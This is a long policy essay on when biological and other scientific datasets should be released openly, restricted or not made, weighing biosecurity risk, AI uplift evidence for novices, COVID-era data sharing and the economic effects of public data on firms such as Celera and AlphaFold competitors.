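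A RAND report of August 2026 takes the same view. It recommends nine measures to limit dangerous information, make materials harder to get, detect misuse and deter attacks (Owens, 2026, *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*). Its lead author, Steph Guerra, supports large public projects to produce biological data for curing diseases, with tiered access to the datasets that are most easily misused.

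Adding controls helps most when they fail for different reasons. If three independent checks each missed one in five dishonest applicants, only one in 125 would pass all three. In practice, the checks overlap. A data facility, a tool's host and a DNA company may all rely on the applicant's institution to vouch for the applicant, so a malicious scientist with a real university post could pass all three.

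## How to decide whether a dataset should be open, restricted or never made

Some dishonest applicants will pass any set of checks, so a dataset's funder has to ask how much harm would remain after restricting access and whether the benefit outweighs that harm. If it doesn't, even under strict controls, the remaining option is not to make the dataset.

### When publication helps defenders more than attackers

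In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) ask when published research is more useful to people who want to misuse it than to people trying to prevent misuse. They wrote about AI research, but their reasoning also applies to datasets.

How much publication helps attackers depends on whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. A criminal group learns nothing from the publication of a software flaw it has already found. A list of dangerous mutations is little use to someone who cannot grow cells. Publication therefore most helps attackers who are skilled enough to use the information but not to discover it themselves, a range of skill that Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone".

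Like attackers, defenders benefit from published knowledge only if they did not already have it and can act on it. But defenders also need a solution, and they have to get it to everyone at risk. They can usually do this for software, because maintainers can often write a fix within days and many computers install it automatically. The flaw also existed before it was published, so an attacker might have found it independently. Disclosing software flaws therefore often helps defenders more than attackers, but Shevlane and Dafoe warn that AI researchers borrowed this conclusion from computer security without good reason to think it holds for AI.

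It holds even less well for viruses. If someone publishes a way for a virus to escape immunity, defenders may have to design, test and manufacture a new vaccine and then persuade billions of people to take it. For some weaknesses there may be no good fix.

Comparing how much a dataset helps attackers with how much it helps defenders leaves out benefits unrelated to defence. Using a protein structure to design a cancer drug does not make an attack any harder, but the drug is still a reason to publish the structure. A dataset that helps attackers more than defenders can therefore still be worth releasing.

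### Building the defence first

A funder can also reduce risk by choosing what to pay for first. *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) proposes delaying technologies that increase a risk and speeding up those that reduce it. The protective technology might make the dangerous one safer, defend people against it, or serve as a less risky substitute, as clean energy does for fossil fuels. Nick Bostrom introduced the term in 2002, and the journal version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), renames the approach.

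Encryption is a current example. Powerful quantum computers could break nearly all of today's encryption. *Differential Technology Development*, a chapter by Sandberg, one of the paper's co-authors, describes how Google, the US National Security Agency and others are racing to put replacements in place first. A government could treat biological data the same way by paying for measurements that improve outbreak detection, DNA screening and broadly protective vaccines before paying for measurements of how viruses escape immunity. The improved defences could then reduce the harm done with the riskier data.

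Sandberg also explains why it is easier to speed up a defence than to hold back a danger. Suppose 20 laboratories could each publish the same dangerous dataset. All of them mean well, but each has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that publication is safe. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one publishes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64.

The figures are invented, but the chance approaches certainty as the number of laboratories grows. By contrast, a protective dataset needs only one funder to see its value.

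His survey of past bans suggests that they tended to work when a technology needed large, expensive and visible facilities, when few people wanted it, and when one body could enforce the rule. They tended to fail against things that were cheap to make and hard to monitor. In the 1990s, for example, the US government tried to limit the spread of strong encryption, but people could easily copy the code. A dataset on how viruses work should therefore be easier to restrict before the experiments, when it depends on a specialised laboratory and a grant, than after publication, when it is a file that people can copy.

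One objection to this approach is that people disagree about which technologies are protective. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, points out that a missile shield looks defensive but could make its owner more willing to strike first. Even a vaccine could help an attacker who gives it only to his own side. Nielsen still thinks vaccines are protective on balance, and he wants independent experts to reassess such judgements regularly. When vaccine designers and attackers would want the same data, it is more useful for a funder to ask who will be able to get it than whether it is defensive.

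Experts can also miss a danger. In the 1960s, Soviet military censors let the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on surfaces that do not reflect radar because they saw no military value in it. American engineers translated his book and used it in developing the stealth bomber. Sandberg thinks predicting a risk is easier when it comes from a defining feature of the technology, as in experiments intended to make a virus spread more easily.

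*Notes on risk compensation* describes how developers may take more risks when others do more safety work. A government with better vaccines might likewise release more dangerous data. That would be reasonable if the vaccines lowered the risk by more than the release raised it, but someone would have to check that they did.

### A simple test

These arguments identify what matters but not how to weigh it. A rough way to compare the choices is

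value = (share of benefit kept × B) − (share of harm left × H) − cost.

B is the benefit of releasing the dataset openly, minus the cost of collecting it. H is the expected harm of releasing it openly, compared with nobody making it. The last term is the cost of running the controls. All three must be in the same units, such as money or years of healthy life.

Suppose, for illustration, that B is 100 and that managed access keeps 80% of the benefit, leaves 30% of the harm and costs 5.

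| Choice | Benefit kept | Harm left | Cost of controls | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | 100% | 100% | 0 | 100 − H |
| Managed access | 80% | 30% | 5 | 75 − 0.3H |
| Not making the data | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |

Open release is worth 100 − H, and managed access is worth 75 − 0.3H. The two are equal when H is about 36, and managed access is worth nothing when H is 250. Open release is therefore best if H is below about 36, managed access is best from there to 250, and above 250 it is better not to make the data.

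The result depends heavily on how well the controls work. If leaks mean that managed access leaves 90% of the harm, its value falls to 75 − 0.9H. Open release is then better whenever H is below 100, and not making the data is better whenever H is above 100, so managed access is never the best choice. More generally, managed access can be best only if

share of harm left < share of benefit kept − cost ÷ B.

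With the numbers above, the right-hand side is 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75, so the controls must prevent more than a quarter of the harm. A slow committee lowers the share of benefit kept, which makes this condition harder to meet. A government considering a secure facility should therefore estimate how often data would leak from it and how many honest researchers would give up on using it.

One objection is that nobody knows the expected harm, H. For a pandemic virus, H is a tiny probability multiplied by an enormous loss. No expert can reliably tell whether a dataset raises the chance of a disaster by one in 10,000 or one in 40,000, but the decision can depend on which is right. If the disaster would cause 1,000,000 units of harm, the first figure makes H 100, so managed access is best, while the second makes H 25, so the data should be open.

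The test is still useful because it shows how precise an estimate of H has to be. In this example, managed access is the best choice over a sevenfold range of H, so a funder who is fairly sure that H lies within that range does not need a better estimate. But the test adds up gains and losses regardless of who receives them. A drug company and its patients may get most of the benefit of a virus dataset, while people in a country with few vaccines bear most of the harm. A government could reasonably give that harm extra weight.

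### What it is worth to wait

Suppose H is equally likely to be 20 or 200. Open release is worth 80 if H is 20 and −100 if H is 200, an average of −10. Managed access is worth 69 and 15 in the same two cases, an average of 42.

If the funder expects to learn the true value of H, it can do better by starting with managed access and opening the data if H turns out to be low. The data is then worth 80 or 15, an average of 47.5, of which 5.5 comes from the option to open it later.

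Starting with open release gives the funder no such option, because it cannot take the data back if H turns out to be 200. If it could, and nobody had misused the data in the meantime, starting open would also be worth 47.5 instead of −10. Most of the case for caution in this example therefore comes from release being permanent.

The calculation makes waiting look slightly better than it is, because it assumes that the funder learns H quickly and that data opened later is as useful as data opened at once. Experience with patents suggests that the second assumption is wrong. Since 1952 a US law has let the government order inventors to keep patents secret for national security. Sandberg reports that these orders seem to have kept inventions out of the public domain, but that they also reduced later inventions and commercial use, even after the government lifted them.

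Waiting also has no value if nobody is trying to find out what H is. A government that restricts a dataset for this reason should pay for the research that could justify opening it, such as a comparison of models trained with and without similar data. It should also set a date to review the decision, or a temporary restriction could easily become permanent.

### Evidence on harm from a laboratory trial

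Nobody can safely measure H directly, but researchers can study parts of it, such as whether people without training could make a virus with help from AI. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and general-purpose models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The companies' biological safety classifiers were switched off.

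Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a harmless virus common in gene therapy and received no technical instruction. The main measure was whether they completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%), and the difference was not significant.

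People with AI did somewhat better on the intermediate steps. About 69% of them grew cells successfully, against 55% of the others, although this difference could be due to chance. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

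That range is wide enough to change a decision. Suppose a dataset would have an H of 30 if AI gave novices no help, and that harm rises in proportion to their success. If AI multiplies their success by 1.4, H is about 43, which favours managed access in the example above. At the bottom of the range H is 22, which favours open release, and at the top it is 79.

The trial was also too small to answer its question. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish, but so few people in either group did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. Others had also expected more success. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts to predict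 the results. Hong and colleagues report forecasts of 12% without AI and 27% with it.

AI helps novices much more when the work stays on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology questions and programming tasks. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had also taken. The models often did better alone than novices did using them. OpenAI's o3, one of the models in the laboratory trial, had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI.

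The two studies probably differ in their results because novices at a laboratory bench lack knowledge and manual skill. Participants in Hong and colleagues' trial had trouble getting correct DNA sequences and reagents from the models, and a novice may not notice a wrong answer. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because it is easier to learn a manual skill by watching someone.

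The trial is therefore some evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn many novices into competent virologists. It is much weaker evidence about today's models, which are far more capable, or about models connected to automated laboratories. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. But participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain the materials or combine the separate tasks into one project, so the trial may overstate what a novice could do alone.

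A trial of novices also cannot show how much functional data would help experts, who matter more for decisions about such data. A trained virologist can already grow cells and assemble DNA but may not know which changes would make a virus more dangerous, which is why this person falls in Shevlane and Dafoe's Goldilocks zone.

If better AI helps more people learn to do laboratory work, more people will enter that zone, and the H of every dangerous dataset already online will rise, including datasets that were reasonably safe when published. Someone deciding whether to release a dataset today has to consider the AI that people will have for as long as the data remains useful.

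### Three datasets

The table applies the test to protein structures, functional virus data and public records of software flaws. B is again 100, and the figures for managed access are the original ones. The values of H are invented for illustration.

| | Protein structures | Functional virus data | Records of software flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would attackers learn it anyway? | Few attacks depend on it | Often not, because the experiments are difficult | Often, by finding the flaw themselves |
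| Can defenders fix the weakness? | There is rarely one to fix | Slowly, with vaccines and drugs | Usually, with an update |
| Illustrative H | 5 | 120, or 400 for the riskiest experiments | 150 before a fix, 20 after |
| Best choice | Open release | Managed access, or not making the data | Managed access, then open release |

For protein structures, open release is worth 95 and managed access 73.5. The Protein Data Bank has users throughout medicine and biology, and checking them all would be expensive and prevent very little harm. A funder could still treat the structures of a few virus proteins differently.

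For functional virus data with an H of 120, open release is worth −20 and managed access is worth 39. This supports the stricter Biosecurity Data Levels if the data adds dangerous abilities, which researchers have not yet tested directly, and if the secure facility leaks less than UK Biobank's platform did.

Some experiments are so risky that even managed access is a bad choice. With an H of 400, managed access is worth −45. The most likely candidates for cancellation are experiments that produce BDL-4 data, because they can create a more dangerous virus as well as a record of it. Scientists can still pursue a cancelled experiment's purpose in other ways. Sandberg suggests putting more effort into vaccines that protect against the whole class of viruses involved. Scientists might also answer part of the question with a harmless virus, or with single proteins that cannot infect anyone.

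The argument for not making a dataset is weaker if another laboratory is about to make it anyway. Holding back then prevents little harm, and the first laboratory may lose the chance to put the data in a secure facility. But "someone else will do it" is an easy excuse, so the funder should be able to name the other laboratory and should first try to reach an agreement with it.

Software flaws differ from virus experiments because the danger exists whether or not anyone records it. If nobody records a flaw, customers remain exposed without knowing it. The US government's National Vulnerability Database lists known flaws publicly so that organisations can check their own systems. The main decision is when to publish. In this example, before a fix exists, open release is worth −50 and telling only the maintainers is worth 30. Once a fix is available, open release is worth 80.

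Publishing a software flaw after a fix is released still puts people at risk if they have not installed the fix. Some old medical and industrial machines cannot easily be updated, and AI that quickly turns a description of a flaw into a working attack makes any delay in updating more dangerous. Publishers can hold back technical details for longer while still telling users which products to update. They cannot wait indefinitely, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to work out what changed.

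### COVID-19 and the outbreak exception

A dataset's benefit and its potential for harm can both rise suddenly. Researchers openly shared the first genome of SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, on 10 January 2020, before most governments had begun an emergency response. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* reports that within weeks laboratories worldwide were studying how the virus attaches to human cells. Moderna and BioNTech were using such data to choose vaccine candidates before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March.

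The genome alone would probably have been BDL-1 data, which requires only registration. But measurements of how mutations affected the virus's ability to enter cells or escape antibodies might have been BDL-3 or even BDL-4. These measurements were among the most useful data for designing vaccines, but they were also what someone would want to make the virus more dangerous.

If the benefit B and the harm H both rise tenfold, the best choice hardly changes, because the test depends mainly on the ratio between them. An outbreak can change the best choice because delay then loses much more of the benefit. Suppose a slow approval process means that managed access keeps only 50% of the benefit instead of 80%. Its value becomes 45 − 0.3H, and open release is better until H reaches about 79, up from 36. At an H of 60, open release is worth 40, so managed access is better in an ordinary year, when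 it is worth 57, but not in an outbreak, when it is worth 27.

Bloomfield and colleagues propose an exception for major outbreaks, which would avoid such delays if it took effect quickly. In the *Science* version of their proposal, panels of experts could grant it. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* supports the framework but doubts that a panel could act in time. In January 2020 nobody knew how far the virus would spread, and the panel might not have met yet. The most valuable weeks may be over by the time an outbreak is clearly significant.

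An automatic rule would be faster. For example, restrictions could lift for 60 days whenever a national health agency confirms that a new virus is spreading between people, unless the panel votes to keep them. This would sometimes open data on a virus that soon disappeared. The rule would also have to define the data it covers narrowly, so that a small outbreak of one influenza strain did not lift restrictions on all influenza data.

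But a 60-day exception has permanent effects, because people will keep their copies and may use them to train models on related viruses long after the outbreak ends. For the most dangerous measurements, speeding up managed access would be safer than suspending it. A government could approve vaccine makers, public health laboratories and academic groups in advance, and give them access within hours of a new outbreak. Open release could then cover the genome, basic structures and any other data that many unknown researchers would need. The plan's weakness is that useful work in 2020 also came from people nobody would have thought to approve in advance.

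COVID-19 also provides some evidence that conditions on access need not reduce the supply of data. Sheehan and Leonelli's *Reconciling Data Actionability and Accountability in Global Health Research* compares two collections of SARS-CoV-2 genomes. GISAID, which began as a way to share bird flu data, requires users to prove their identity, and to get permission from the scientists who contributed the genomes before republishing them. The European Nucleotide Archive lets anyone download its data and does not track who does. By May 2024, GISAID held more than 16 million assembled genomes, about 8 million more than the open archive.

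One likely reason is that GISAID promised contributors credit for their work, which encouraged laboratories in more countries to share. If so, conditions on access can increase the amount of data available as well as limit its use. The comparison is imperfect because the open archive concentrates on raw data, which lets users reassemble the genomes themselves. Many scientists also found GISAID too restrictive. In January 2021 the managers of the open archive published a letter calling for unrestricted sharing of the genomes, and more than 800 people signed it. Others criticised GISAID for its speed and data quality.

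GISAID's rules were meant to protect contributors, not to stop a bioweapon, and they were much lighter than those proposed for BDL-3. Its record suggests that registration can work during a pandemic. It is still unknown whether a secure facility that requires approval for each project could keep up. A government could find out before the next outbreak by running a timed exercise with a harmless virus.

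## How public data affects private firms

Laboratories gave GISAID more genomes partly because it promised them credit. A company that collects data usually wants to profit from it, so a free public dataset may either supply the company with useful data or compete with the company's own data at a price it cannot undercut.

Free data can affect private firms in four ways. It makes entry cheaper, because a new firm no longer has to buy or collect the data itself. It can crowd out private data collection, because few customers pay for data they can get for free. It saves established firms money they would have spent on data anyway. And it can prompt new private investment, because a firm that knows where to look for a drug or a mineral deposit is more willing to pay for the search.

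Governments usually hope public data will make it cheaper for new firms to enter a market and will encourage new investment. Savings for established firms only move money from taxpayers to shareholders, unless the firms lower their prices or do more research. Public data can also crowd out private data collection, which is not always harmful. If five drug companies would each have measured the same proteins, one public dataset saves four rounds of duplicate work. Crowding out is harmful when a company abandons plans to collect better or different data.

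### Why firms keep useful data to themselves

Jones and Tonetti illustrate data hoarding with the example of software that learns to recognise skin cancer from labelled images. If each hospital network trains the software only on images of its own patients, every network gets worse software than it would by training on images from the whole country. But a network may still refuse to sell its images to a rival.

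A firm and its rival may find no price at which both would agree to trade data. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a network would lose $5 million a year in profit if a rival obtained its medical images and launched a better product. The rival would earn only $4 million a year from the images, because competition between the two would push prices down. The rival would therefore not pay enough to cover the network's loss, and the images would go unsold even if better diagnosis would be worth $20 million a year to patients.

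Jones and Tonetti argue in *Consumers should own their data* that exclusive rights to data inhibit the competition that drives innovation. Patients who owned their images could sell them to every developer. A government could achieve much the same result by paying for the images and publishing them where privacy allows. Unlike the hospital network, the government loses no profit when a new firm replaces an old one.

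However, a firm may not be able to use the data that others share. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Is data nonrivalrous* points out that Tesla may record its driving data so unusually that records from Uber and Waymo are useless to it. The paper claims that the model's equation then fails, but the simple version given earlier still holds, since each firm just learns from its own data. The practical point is still sound, and it favours public datasets in a single format over a rule that makes firms exchange whatever data they have.

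The gain also depends on how much data a firm already has. Jones and Tonetti cite research showing that Amazon's sales forecasts for a product improved with the square root of the number of weeks of data on it. At that rate, four times as much data makes a forecast only twice as good. A free dataset would therefore improve a newcomer's product more than that of a company with years of its own records.

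### When free data brings in a competitor

A firm enters a market if the gross profit it expects, G, is greater than its data costs, D, plus its other costs, C. Free data removes D, so it changes the decision only if

C < G < C + D.

The table shows two invented markets. In each, a second firm is deciding whether to compete with an established one.

| | Cheap to enter | Expensive to enter |
|---|---|---|
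| Expected gross profit | $60m | $400m |
| Other costs | $30m | $500m |
| Data costs | $50m | $50m |
| Result if the firm pays for data | −$20m | −$150m |
| Result if data is free | +$30m | −$100m |

In the cheaper market, free data turns the second firm's expected loss into an expected profit, so it enters. In the expensive market, the second firm still expects to lose $100 million and stays out. The only change there is that the established firm saves what it would have spent on the data.

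More firms may enter after the second. If a third firm's entry would reduce each firm's gross profit to $40 million, the third firm could still make $10 million after costs, so it would enter. Much of the benefit then goes to customers through lower prices.

Free data can still be expensive to use. If the second firm in the cheaper market had to spend $35 million cleaning and labelling the data, it would expect to lose $5 million and would stay out. The established firm may already employ people who do this work. Raw files may therefore help only established firms, so a government that wants new competitors should pay to make the data AI-ready.

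A company that plans to spend $50 million on a dataset to sell has to consider whether customers will still pay for it once the government releases its own. Governments can limit wasted spending by announcing early what data they will publish and when.

Developers of specialised tools are often closer to the cheaper market, while developers of leading general-purpose models are closer to the expensive one because they spend so much on computing.

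### Whether firms invest more

Public maps of cancer mutations provide good evidence that free data can prompt private investment. *Charted Territory* (Kao, 2023) linked 168 large mapping studies to clinical trials between 2004 and 2016. Some of the maps came from government programmes, such as the NIH's Cancer Genome Atlas, and others from institutions such as Johns Hopkins University.

Researchers may have mapped the most promising cancers first, in which case companies would have run more trials on them anyway. Kao therefore compared genes within the same cancer, before and after a study reported a mutation:

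Y = α + β × Disclosed + gene–cancer effect + cancer–year effect + error

Y is 1 if a company ran a trial related to that gene in that cancer in that year, and 0 if not. The variable Disclosed changes from 0 to 1 once a study has reported a mutation, so β is the resulting change in the chance of a trial. The gene–cancer effect removes lasting differences in how promising the targets are. The cancer–year effect removes anything that affects a whole cancer in a given year, such as a new technology.

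Before disclosure, each gene-cancer pair had about a 1.4% chance per year of a private phase II trial, the first major test of whether a drug works. Disclosure raised that chance by 0.94 percentage points, or 66%. Trials by public institutions hardly changed. Private trials rose by 154% after the maps identified mutations likely to drive a cancer, but by only 38% after they identified other mutations.

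More trials do not necessarily lead to more medicines. Kao's analysis of trial results covers only 165 trials. Trials with information from a map were more likely to report a good outcome, but other differences between the trials could explain that. She estimates very roughly that spending $2 billion on mapping leads to four more cancer drugs with a market value of $4 billion.

The study measures the effect of letting companies read a finding for free. The effect of free training data may differ, because companies must spend more to train a model before anyone learns anything from the data. The study also measures the effect of publication regardless of who paid for the research, so it cannot show that government funding was necessary.

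Charging for data can also discourage investment, as the race to sequence the human genome showed. The public Human Genome Project began in 1990 and, from 1996, posted its sequences online within 24 hours. Celera, a private company, began sequencing in 1999 and published a draft in 2001. Academics could use Celera's data freely for non-commercial research, but companies had to pay for access and negotiate a licence for any product. These terms applied to a gene only until the public project also sequenced it, which took two years at most.

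Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, identified 1,682 genes that Celera had sequenced first, about 6% of the total. By 2009 scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers on each of them, compared with 2.1 on other genes sequenced in the same year. Laboratories offered diagnostic tests using 3% of the Celera genes and 5.4% of the others.

Part of this gap arose because the public project had first targeted genes with known medical value, leaving Celera with less promising ones. To account for this, Williams followed the same genes before and after Celera's terms ended. She also compared Celera genes that became free in 2002 with those that became free in 2003, since the two groups had attracted similar interest beforehand. Across her tests, Celera's terms reduced later research and products by about 20–30%.

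The loss also persisted after Celera's terms ended. Research on the genes freed in 2003 increased, but knowledge of how they affect health and other traits never caught up with knowledge of those freed in 2002. Williams could not rule out that an extra year under the terms led to the permanent loss of a full year of research.

Fees alone probably don't explain this, because a company and a data owner should both be willing to sign a licence that leaves them better off. But if the company develops a test before negotiating, it has already spent its money, so the owner can demand a large share of the profit. If the company negotiates first, the owner may not know what the test will cost to develop and may ask for too much. An AI developer who needs data from many owners would face this problem with each of them.

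Williams leaves open whether the world would have been better off without Celera. After the company announced its plans in 1998, the public project moved its finish date from 2005 to 2003, and many observers credit the competition. If Celera made the whole genome available sooner, that gain could outweigh the harm from its terms. Williams suggests that a lump-sum payment might have been better than the rights Celera used. For instance, a government could have bought the data and published it. A government could do the same with a private dataset useful for training AI, if it and the owner could agree on a price.

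### Whether newcomers or established firms gain

Landsat is a NASA programme that photographs the Earth from space, and gold companies use its images to look for promising rock formations. Clouds and technical failures left some regions without usable images for longer than others. These delays had little to do with how much gold was in the ground, so Nagaraj (2022), in *The Private Impact of Public Data*, could compare mapped and unmapped regions fairly. Once a region had been mapped, the rate of significant gold discoveries nearly doubled, and the share made by new entrants rose from about 10% to 25%.

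Established firms gained too. If both figures describe the same discoveries, a region that once produced 100 would produce about 200 after mapping. Discoveries by new entrants would rise from 10 to 50, and those by established firms from 90 to 150. New firms can therefore enter while established firms also make savings, and a falling market share does not mean that established firms are worse off.

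The best evidence that public data helps small firms comes from gold exploration, which differs from AI. A satellite image helps a small company choose where to explore. An AI developer needs data for a different reason, and must still pay for computers, engineers and a way to reach customers. The result applies best to small specialised models, where those costs are modest.

The cancer maps had a less clear effect on competition. Established firms are better placed to run trials of new uses for previously tested drugs, so Kao compared these with trials of novel drugs. She also separated firms by how many papers on genetic sequencing they had published before 2004, as a rough measure of how much they already knew.

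| Private trials | Yearly chance before disclosure | Increase in percentage points | Increase relative to before |
|---|---|---|---|
| New uses of tested drugs | 1.0% | 0.63 | 64% |
| Novel drugs | 0.5% | 0.33 | 64% |
| Firms with little earlier sequencing research | 1.2% | 0.63 | 51% |
| Firms with much earlier sequencing research | 0.3% | 0.25 | 89% |

Kao concludes that the maps favoured firms with tested drugs and firms that had known little about cancer genes. Both conclusions rest on gains measured in percentage points. In relative terms, tested and novel drugs gained equally, so the mix of trials hardly changed. Firms with more sequencing research also grew faster in relative terms. The count of published papers is an imperfect measure of what a firm knows, because a firm that kept its sequencing secret would seem to know little.

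In *Finding Diamonds in the Rough*, Tranchero (2023) studies predictions about which drug research might succeed and concludes that they strengthen firms that already know the subject, rather than putting all firms on an equal footing. A likely reason is that such predictions include many false leads, which an experienced company can discard before spending money on them.

AlphaFold's free predictions seem to have helped researchers at lower-ranked universities, judging by their share of papers in top journals (Divakaruni, Bares and Phalippou, 2025, *AI-qualizing Science*). But a university can publish a discovery without paying for the trials and factories that a drug company needs, so this is weak evidence on whether small companies gained.

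Together these studies suggest that free data helps newcomers most when they can act on it cheaply. If using the data also requires rare expertise or a portfolio of tested drugs, established firms may gain at least as much.

### Whether free data displaces private collection

The evidence on crowding out is indirect because no study here compares what companies spent on collecting data before and after a government released a free version.

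Celera's sales show that free data does not immediately destroy the market for paid data. Drug companies reportedly paid it between $5 million and $15 million a year, and universities and non-profit organisations between $7,500 and $15,000 per laboratory, although these customers knew that the public project would release the same genes by 2003. Craig Venter, who led Celera, said his customers did not want to wait. The public project was already eight years old when Celera formed, so it had not stopped the company from starting either.

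Celera stopped sequencing when it published its draft in 2001, while the public project carried on, and it later became a healthcare company. This is consistent with public data crowding out private sequencing, since Celera had little left to sell once the public project was finished, but Williams does not test whether this was the reason. Kao finds that public cancer maps can substitute for a firm's own genetic information, which suggests that companies might do less mapping themselves, but she measured their trials, not their spending on maps.

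AlphaFold 2 allows a closer test of whether free information replaces costly measurement. In July 2021 DeepMind released hundreds of thousands of predicted protein structures free of charge, and by 2022 there were more than 200 million. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that the number of structures determined by experiment barely changed, and that researchers did not move towards proteins that AlphaFold predicts badly. Many used its predictions to help interpret their own measurements, which made experiments easier.

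*How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge* (Mohnen and Gans, 2026) reaches a more worrying conclusion about what scientists chose to measure. The study followed about 530,000 proteins and compared those that AlphaFold 2 predicted well with those it predicted badly. The rate at which scientists deposited experimental structures rose by 41% for proteins with a usable prediction along their whole length, relative to proteins with none. Deposits of further structures for proteins already in the archive rose by 64%, but deposits of first structures for unsolved proteins did not rise.

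The 41% rise found by Mohnen and Gans is compatible with Hill and Stein's finding of almost no change, because Mohnen and Gans compare some proteins with others, while Hill and Stein's figure covers the whole archive. Deposits can move towards well-predicted proteins without the total growing much.

The shift also changed the data available to train later AI. Scientists deposited more structures of proteins in new shapes or attached to other molecules, which are useful for designing drugs, but fewer from unfamiliar protein families or with novel folds. This crowding out affected the variety of the data more than its quantity.

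Mohnen and Gans explain this with a model of what laboratories gain. Once a protein's structure has been predicted, measuring its basic shape is less valuable, but studying how it moves or binds to a drug is cheaper. Laboratories earn credit for useful results about familiar proteins but little extra for solving the structure of an isolated one, even if that structure would help a future model predict a whole new family. Public funders could correct this by paying more for structures very different from any in the archive.

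Companies keep many structures private, so the archive cannot show whether they now do fewer experiments. The free product in this case was a set of predictions from a company's model, which scientists may trust less than public measurements. A government that released measurements might therefore displace more private work.

### Protein prediction after AlphaFold 2

AlphaFold's free predictions of protein structures have not yet produced a clear rise in drug research. Hill and Stein found more basic research on proteins whose structures AlphaFold had revealed for the first time. They found no increase over three years in tests of whether potential drugs bind to those proteins, but their estimates are imprecise. Drug development has other bottlenecks, and a company may have little interest in a protein until biologists work out its role in a disease.

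The Innovation Growth Lab (2025), which studies innovation policy, examined 5 million publications, clinical articles, patents and protein structures. According to its *AI and science are colliding*, research linked to AlphaFold 2 had only moderate and mixed effects on patents and clinical work. The lab also found that AlphaFold 2 encouraged exploration, which is hard to reconcile with the narrowing that Mohnen and Gans report, though the two may define exploration differently. Google DeepMind supported the lab's study, and *AI in science*, also by the lab, states that the lab kept full control of its methods.

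DeepMind restricted access to the next version more tightly. In May 2024 it announced AlphaFold 3 with Isomorphic Labs, a drug discovery company with the same parent. The model predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules, which include most drugs, so it has more obvious commercial value than AlphaFold 2. At first, outside scientists could use it only through a website that limited daily predictions, offered a restricted choice of small molecules and barred commercial use. Isomorphic, however, could use the model to develop drugs, including with partners such as Eli Lilly and Novartis.

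Many scientists objected that they could not properly check or extend the published AlphaFold 3 results without the code. In November 2024 DeepMind released the code and offered the weights to academics who applied, still for non-commercial use only. A small drug company therefore could not use AlphaFold 3 in its work, even if it had the computers to run it.

These limits did not hold competitors back for long, because most of the experimental structures used to train AlphaFold 3 were in the Protein Data Bank. Chai Discovery, a start-up, released a similar model called Chai-1 in September 2024. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released Boltz-1 in November under a licence that permits commercial use. Both teams reported accuracy close to AlphaFold 3's on standard tests. The Chinese companies Baidu and ByteDance also built versions.

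This resembles the cheaper market in the entry example. The data was free and a university group or a young company could afford the remaining costs, so DeepMind had serious rivals within about six months. DeepMind had also described its method in a scientific paper, which saved the others much of the work of inventing one. But that description would have been far less useful if AlphaFold 3 had depended on structures that only DeepMind owned.

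Competition has since shifted towards private data. Drug companies have determined the structures of thousands of their own candidate molecules bound to proteins. They publish only some of these structures, which are the kind drug designers most want a model to predict. A company that trains a free model on its private collection can get better predictions than a rival that has only the public archive.

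Some companies jointly train models on such collections without handing them over. In 2025 AbbVie, Johnson & Johnson and others began to train OpenFold3, an open model similar to AlphaFold 3, on their private structures through federated learning. Each company trains a copy of the model on its own computers and sends only the parameter changes to a central service, which merges them. This eases the problem that Jones and Tonetti describe, because a company can learn from its rivals' data without showing them its own.

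The arrangement may not help newcomers. A start-up has few structures to contribute, so if only contributors can use the finished model, the gap between large drug companies and everyone else widens. Public data would then make an ordinary model cheap to build, but the best models would still depend on a private collection. A government that wants more competition in drug design might do better to buy binding measurements than to add more protein structures to the public supply.

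### How restricting access affects competition

Limiting access to data could keep out competitors that free data might bring in. China's facial recognition industry provides the closest evidence on the effects of a government sharing data only with chosen firms. Police agencies there hire AI companies to analyse street camera video, and a company that wins a contract gains access to footage that others cannot obtain.

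Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, identified 7,837 facial recognition firms and matched them to government contracts and software registrations. A contract brings a firm money and a better reputation as well as data. To isolate the effect of the data, they grouped firms by whether their first police contract came from an area with many or few modern cameras per person, then compared how each group's output changed after the contract.

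Over three years, firms with data-rich contracts released about 1.9 more commercial products than firms with data-poor ones, an increase of 20.2% over their earlier output. They also released 2.9 more products for government use. The gain in commercial products from the data was larger than any loss from engineers moving to police work. The firms could use the same data, or algorithms trained on it, to build software for both the police and shops.

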